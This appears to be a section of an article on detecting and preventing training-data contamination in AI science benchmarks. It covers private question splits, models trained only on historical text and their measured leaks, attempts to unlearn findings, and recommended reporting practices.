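Publishing part of the benchmark is a reasonable compromise, provided the builders choose that part at random. Suppose the imaginary team writes 1,500 questions, publishes 1,000 and keeps 500 private. A year later, a new model scores 78% on the public questions and 71% on the private ones. Because the split was random, the two sets are unlikely to differ much in difficulty, and the 7-point gap is larger than its margin of error of about 5 points. The team would have good evidence that the model had trained on the public questions.

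The test detects only item contamination, and it works only while the private questions stay private. Testing a closed model sends the questions to its developer's servers, so the team has to trust the developer not to train on them.

Copyright can prevent builders from releasing all of a benchmark's material. *InquiTree* (2026) tests AI agents on research problems taken from papers. Its results cover 30 papers, but the public release includes only those whose materials the builders could legally distribute, so other researchers can repeat only part of the evaluation.

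Single-use sets, like ArxivRoll's, avoid some of these problems because the builders publish each set only after scoring the models, but scores from different rounds are hard to compare. If one model scored 70% in January and another scores 73% on new questions in July, the July set may just be easier. To check, the team would have to test the first model on the July set, which is impossible if its developer has withdrawn it.

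### Models trained only on old text

Historical discoveries would make good tests of prediction if their outcomes weren't already in models' training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model on deciding which of two theories reinterpreted earlier findings, using three historical episodes and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% of the time, about chance, after the researchers replaced every name.

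Memory of the history only partly explains the drop in accuracy. Accuracy also fell on the two invented episodes, from 83% to 25%, and these had no history to remember, so replacing the names evidently removed useful meaning as well. Replacing the names also failed to disguise relativity, which the model still got right every time. The researchers attribute this to a recognisable formula.

Training a model only on text from before the discovery avoids the need for disguises. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. It cites a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: could a model trained on text up to 1911 discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915?

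So far, talkie's results are much more modest. The developers gave it and smaller models of the same kind a Python programming test, with a few example programs to learn from. The models solved a small share of the problems when they had 100 attempts at each, and larger models did better. Every correct solution was either one simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, talkie turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

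talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page also offers a modern twin, with the same design and the same amount of computation but trained on web text. The twin does better on average. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The rest may reflect poor scans and different subject matter. In controlled tests, models trained on machine-read copies of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

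A model meant to be trained only on text from before a cutoff date can still contain later information. Levine and colleagues call such models contamination-free by construction, but also report that talkie knows some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Michael Hla's model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the standard version of GPT-1900 included some text from after 1900, so the physics model started from a cleaner version.

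Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured these leaks. (The lead author is not the Luo who worked on BrainBench.) They asked several historical models about 1,744 events and counted an answer as correct if it added accurate information about the event, even without the right year. Few models recalled much about events after their cutoffs, but they also recalled little from before them. Dividing one rate by the other gives a rough estimate of how many later events had leaked into the training data:

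| Model | Cutoff | Recall of earlier events | Recall of later events | Estimated share of later events leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

The true shares could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in few documents and is harder to recall. They could also be lower, since some correct answers may be lucky guesses.

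Leaks into the training data of TypewriterLM, the team's own model, included information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The library records listed only the first year of some journals and other series, so later volumes passed the date filter. A benchmark builder who sorts papers by a journal's catalogue date could make the same mistake.

The leaks are small enough for many experiments, but the models' weakness is a bigger limitation. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test whose questions mostly have four answer options, TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, talkie 35.6% and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, 51.6%. If a historical model fails to rediscover relativity, a more capable model with the same cutoff might still succeed.

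*SciTBERT* (2026) describes models with more recent cutoffs, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, each trained from scratch on papers, patents and web text produced by the end of that year. These models fill in missing words, so they suit cloze questions. If the 2024 model fills in "sugar" in a cloze question from the tomato paper and the 2023 model does not, something from 2024 probably helped, though it could be a different paper on the same subject.

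*The Einstein Test*, an opinion article, proposes a safeguard for any test of rediscovery. Developers would submit their system's design and training procedure before experts chose the discovery. The experts would then supply a dataset of what scientists knew before that discovery was made. This order would prevent developers from tailoring the design to a known answer, but the experts would have to remove every trace of later knowledge from the data.

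Open training data lets outsiders check for such traces, but Spiesberger and colleagues, who searched Olmo 3's data, write that "true hold-out has never been tried". By "true hold-out" they mean a strict separation between training and test material that excludes reworded duplicates as well as exact copies and is verified in open data.

### Removing a finding from a finished model

Training a new model for every discovery is expensive, so some researchers propose removing the discovery from an existing one. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, suggests the following test for a theorem or an algorithm:

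1. Identify the result, its rewordings, and the intermediate results and chains of reasoning that lead to it.
2. Adjust the model's parameters to remove all of these, then check that it can't recall them and that its other abilities are intact.
3. Give the model basic axioms and tools, and ask it to derive the result again. A proof checker or a hidden set of program tests judges its answer.

Yang offers no experiments. The first step also has no natural stopping point, because a theorem follows from its axioms, and removing everything that implies it would remove the axioms too. The model may remember the answer if the researchers remove too little, but even a model that reasons well could fail if they remove too much.

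Methods for removing claims from trained models also don't work well enough yet. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took claims from papers in Dolma and wrote two sets of questions about them, each in a different form. They then trained models to forget the answers to one set. If a model had lost the claim itself, it should also have done worse on the other set.

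These are the results for an Olmo 3 model with one of the methods, which trains the model to get the chosen questions wrong while preserving its answers to others:

| Source of the claims | Questions used for removal | Other questions about the same claims |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science papers | 94.2% to 58.2% | 89.2% to 88.2% |
| Medical papers | 78.6% to 35.8% | 66.0% to 61.1% |
| Retracted papers | 87.9% to 44.6% | 84.6% to 78.5% |

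The forgetting was mostly limited to the questions used for removal, with some exceptions. When the researchers swapped the two sets of questions for the retracted papers, accuracy on the questions not used for removal fell from 87.9% to 54.9%. A second method, applied to a Llama model with the medical claims, lowered accuracy on both sets by more than 40 points. But it also lowered the model's MMLU score from 65% to 47%, so it had damaged much more than the model's knowledge of the chosen claims.

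The study also lacks a model trained without these papers, so it is unclear what score complete removal would produce. For now, filtering the data before training, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology data, is more convincing than removing a finding from a trained model.

### What to report

Builders can't always afford several question writers or a specially trained model, but they can publish enough for readers to judge the scores:

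- **Roles:** the exact models or people that wrote the questions, set the key, filtered the drafts and graded the answers, along with any of their relatives among the models tested.
- **Scores without a family's own questions:** for each pair of models, the scores on questions that neither family wrote, next to the overall scores.
- **Dates:** when each paper or its findings first became public, and each model's training cutoff and release date. *InquiTree* lists both dates for its models and marks estimated cutoffs. Where developers disclose no cutoff, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses release dates instead. For two models that came out around the start of August 2025, it compares papers from January to July with papers from September to December, leaving out August.
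- **A closed-book control:** for any test that supplies the paper or web search. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes a quick check for memory, in which five models had to describe ten recent papers from their titles alone. Ten papers are too few for much reassurance, because a model that recognised none of them could still know about a quarter of the full set.
- **An options-only control:** for multiple-choice tests, next to the score expected from guessing.
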